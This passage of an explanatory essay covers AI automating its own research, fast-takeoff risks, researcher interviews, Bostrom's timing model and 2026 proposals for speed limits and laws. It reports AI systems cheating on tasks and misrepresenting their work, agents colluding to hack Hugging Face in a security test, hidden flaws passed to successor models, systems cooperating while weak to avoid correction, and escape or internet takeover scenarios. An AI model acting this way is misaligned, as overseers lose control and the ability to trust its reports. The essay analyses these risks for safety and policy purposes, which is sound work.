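Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about these questions in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found some of them through papers and conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

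Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues later found a similar division in their test.

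Most people at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One researcher who had left one of these companies said people inside had seen earlier objections turn out false. An academic said talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

These numbers show the range of opinion among people who had thought about the subject, but not how common each view is. Most of those invited did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested. One researcher devised the categories for the answers, no one else checked them, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. The paper is also inconsistent about one result. In the summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, only half of the 20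 people who gave a clear answer expected this, and a fifth expected public release.

Those who expected companies to keep their best systems private were at least partly right. A year later, much of the evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up came from its unreleased models. One interviewee at a nonprofit had suggested that the most useful measurement would be how much AI accelerates research inside the leading companies. METR has now tried to measure this at Anthropic, but its assessment did not cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other developer.

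## 2025 and 2026: whether a fast takeoff could be guided

METR took twelve weeks from first seeing Anthropic's data to publishing an assessment. If a takeoff lasted six weeks, a study like that would come out after the takeoff had ended. Anyone who hopes to guide a takeoff therefore has to work out what people could do in the time available and what they would need to prepare beforehand.

### What speed takes away

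Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months. At the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example, its software improves about 1.6-fold from one model to the next, compared with about 100-fold at ten times that pace. Engineers who had tested the old model thoroughly might then know very little about how the new one would behave.

The gap between competitors would widen in the same way. A rival three months behind the leader would face software 100 times as good as its own, up from 1.6 times. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first.

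They also warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors once AI does most of the research. In an invented example, each new model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, which every later model inherits unless somebody finds it. If people have three months to study each model and catch nine flaws in ten, the chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is about 2 per cent. If they have only a week and catch three in ten, the chance rises to about 13 per cent. The real figures could be worse, since people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to recognise a flaw.

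Some defences could keep up. AI might repair holes in software as quickly as attackers found them. But a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. AI could speed up the design of both without speeding up vaccine delivery nearly as much.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the problem by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. The compression matters because people would not think ten times as fast to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the ordinary twentieth century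 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### AI as a safety researcher

AI could also speed up AI safety research, as Good hoped in 1965, and there is now some evidence that it can help. Chan and colleagues, citing *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts had. This problem, known as weak-to-strong, is how to train a strong AI when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves.

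Researchers usually score a solution by how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong pupil it closes. Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent by learning from the weak model's answers, the method has closed three quarters of the gap. With a score like this, an AI can try many ideas and keep the best. It is much harder to score whether a system would still behave well once it could resist correction, because nobody can safely run that test. So the result is good evidence that AI can help with well-defined safety problems, but only weak evidence about the others.

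Safety research also has to keep pace with the research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and does all the research on making systems more powerful, but only 80 per cent of safety research, with people doing the other 20 per cent at their old speed. A safety project that used to take a year now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so safety research is only about 3.6 times as fast as before, while research on more powerful systems is ten times as fast.

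Companies could correct this by slowing the first kind of research or giving more computing power to the second, but competition makes both less attractive. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) expected that developers in a race to be first would invest less in safety and be less willing to accept delays or any control method that made their systems perform worse.

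People would also need to be able to trust the AI that did the safety research. Chan and colleagues note that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, as evidence that recent generations have become harder to oversee. One common way to oversee a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works, but this helps only if that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately worked together during a security test and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

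By September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Most are not known to have done harm. Reviewing that many cases still takes time, and a company would have to do it for every new model.

### One attempt or many?

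Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would have to align a superintelligence correctly on the first attempt. When a bridge falls down, engineers can normally find out why and build the next one better, but a superintelligence with a bad goal would prevent anyone from correcting it. Tests on weaker systems don't solve the problem, because a system with a bad goal may cooperate while it is weak, like Omohundro's chess robot.

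Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that development should stop. As Bostrom summarises their proposal, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has grown up and worked out how to build it safely.

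Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

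Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. The agents were too weak to do lasting damage, so researchers could study what went wrong and try to prevent it, as Amodei hopes. But good behavior by later agents in similar tests wouldn't prove that they would behave well when they could get away with something worse. A faster takeoff would strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because researchers would have fewer intermediate systems to learn from and less time with each.

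### What alignment would leave unsolved

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is not the only thing that matters. They reject the view that people will either fail to align AI and permanently lose control, or succeed and have the AI solve every other problem for them. Even if an AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the owner could use it to seize power. People might also have to deal with new biological weapons, decide who owns resources in space, and settle whether digital minds have rights.

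An aligned superintelligence could help solve some of these problems, but a new weapon might be developed first. Other problems get harder to solve once a superintelligence exists. For example, countries might agree to share power while each fears losing the race to build one, but a country that had already won would have little reason to sign.

They expect these problems to arrive close together because research could grow so fast. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run grows about 25-fold, because each system becomes ten times cheaper to run and computing power grows 2.5-fold. If AI and people were doing equal amounts of research at the start of a year, and these rates continued, total research would be 13 times as large by the end of it.

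The preparations they suggest include:

- spreading data centres and the production of chips across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many users
- making the politicians and company heads who will control AI more competent and accountable
- building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before governments urgently need them
- removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI
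- starting work on laws about digital minds and property in space

Most of these would take years, so people would have to finish them before a takeoff lasting weeks began. The first would also make it harder to slow AI down, because more countries and companies would have powerful AI and would need to agree. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considered the opposite approach, in which one actor gains a decisive advantage and uses it to stabilise the world. That would make coordination easier, but it would also create the concentration of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent.

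### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence might save most people alive now by curing disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die without it. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI development often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

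His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the value of those distant years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33 per cent. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, it would be about 44 per cent, even with 1,400 years to gain.

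The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay expect it to make AI safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which lowers the risk while people wait and some of them die. Suppose that the risk falls at a steady rate k. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

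(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)

If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, k is 0.105 and this level is about 19 per cent. A risk of 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table gives the best waiting time for other cases.

| Risk if launched now | 2 per cent of remaining risk removed each year | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
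| 20 per cent | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 per cent | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 per cent | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when safety research is very fast, but when it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is better unless the risk is extremely high. A pause is therefore worth much more if researchers use it well.

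This version of the model overstates the harm of waiting in the first years. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year means about 200 million deaths annually, but the real figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Using the real figure for the early years would make most of the waits longer.

The larger objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that a decision about timing would have to weigh other important factors. Häggström, who defended the orthogonality thesis, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

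Bostrom found that for many of the values he tried, it was best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In a fast takeoff, a company that paused for a month would also give up far more progress than it would today, possibly with a rival only weeks behind.

### What could work within weeks

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them when there was enough evidence to justify it.

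They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and any incidents involving AI systems used internally. Such reports would help only if they were frequent, because a takeoff that started just after one quarterly report could be over before the next. They think existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research, or don't specify which figures to report.

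A company or government could act on a limit much faster. Chan and colleagues suggest capping how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research jobs inside a data centre. If the operator had already installed the controls and knew whose orders to follow, a pause could take effect within hours. Setting this up during the emergency could take longer than the takeoff. Chan and colleagues also propose keeping automated research on isolated networks, so that a system that tried to escape could not reach other computers. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one it favours.

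Emergency plans could help within days. They would cover loss of control over AI, sudden job losses, international crises, and large cyberattacks or disease outbreaks. Governments could rehearse them in war games. Plans can specify whom officials should call and which systems to disconnect, but stopping an outbreak may still require a vaccine that hasn't been made.

Countries would also need a way to check that others were keeping any agreement to slow down. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop the tools for this before they need them. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), among other works, on verifying agreements and deterring a country that races ahead. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*.

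### A speed limit

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that two Anthropic researchers had recently resigned with warnings of their own. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

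Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

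Putting evaluators inside the companies would be the most useful of the three steps in a takeoff lasting weeks, because they would already be there when it started. But they would need the power to stop something, or a direct way to reach someone who had that power.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli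 e chiede una legge*.

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, so its effect is easy to calculate:

| Wait before a model may help to build its successor | Most generations in a year if building one takes no time | If building one takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 4 |
| 14 days | 26 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 2.0 |

Any of these waits would prevent singular growth if everybody obeyed it, because the time each round of improvement takes could no longer shrink towards zero. But growth could still be extremely fast. If building a model took almost no time and each generation doubled software quality, a 60-day wait would allow a 64-fold improvement every year, compared with about sixfold at the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example.

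A 14-day wait changes very little while a large training run takes three months, but it would matter much more if training became quick. The wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves, so a speed limit would also need the safety thresholds. Developers can also improve an existing model, or the tools around it, without training a new one, so the law would have to specify whether those improvements count.

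Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him if generations become very short, though a 90-day wait would be a real restriction at present. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could let companies proceed dangerously with official approval.

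### Why not stop?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He believes companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company took part. A yes would mean the disagreement is mainly about whether such an agreement is possible, while a no would mean it is about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth.

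Anthropic had partly answered this in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. No such agreement followed Amodei's September essay. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

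Amodei's own conditions may make an agreement harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. A larger American lead would give American companies more room to slow down without being overtaken, but China would have less reason to cooperate with countries that are deliberately keeping it behind.

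### Promises and laws

By early December 2026, hardly any of the measures that would slow a takeoff were legally binding. Two American states have laws on the most advanced AI. California's already applies, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Chan and colleagues think these and other rules do too little about automated research inside companies. A company can also comply without revealing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for the Californian law but treats a separate policy as the real one.

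The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). None of this would stop a takeoff, although an auditor already inside a company might notice one sooner.

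Four days before the accord, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel for the two countries to exchange reports of AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. A working channel could help within hours, for instance if one country mistook a runaway AI's cyberattack for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

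| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's AI laws | Binding | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | None | Signed by six companies |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | No limit on development | Announced in September |
| Evaluators inside companies | None | Six METR researchers at Anthropic since mid-October; OpenAI has promised the same |
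| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Announced on 30 November |
| Amodei's five principles | None | Outline of a possible law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Binding if passed | Introduced in September |

The evaluators are the clearest change since October, but Mowshowitz thinks their access falls short of what the companies promised. Even a well-meaning company may limit access to protect its trade secrets.

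Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". They will have plenty to work on, since Punto Informatico says the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But six weeks is much shorter than the one or two years Amodei had hoped for in September. Two months before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI had halted the rollout of its own new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both pauses were voluntary, and each company can decide when to end its own.

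The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until the United States has comprehensive federal rules. The ban is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but an American law would not bind developers in other countries.

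According to Punto Informatico, some federal law on AI has become more likely since the Democrats won control of Congress in November, although Trump could veto it. Amodei says getting his five principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI policy, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported so far was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, he suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
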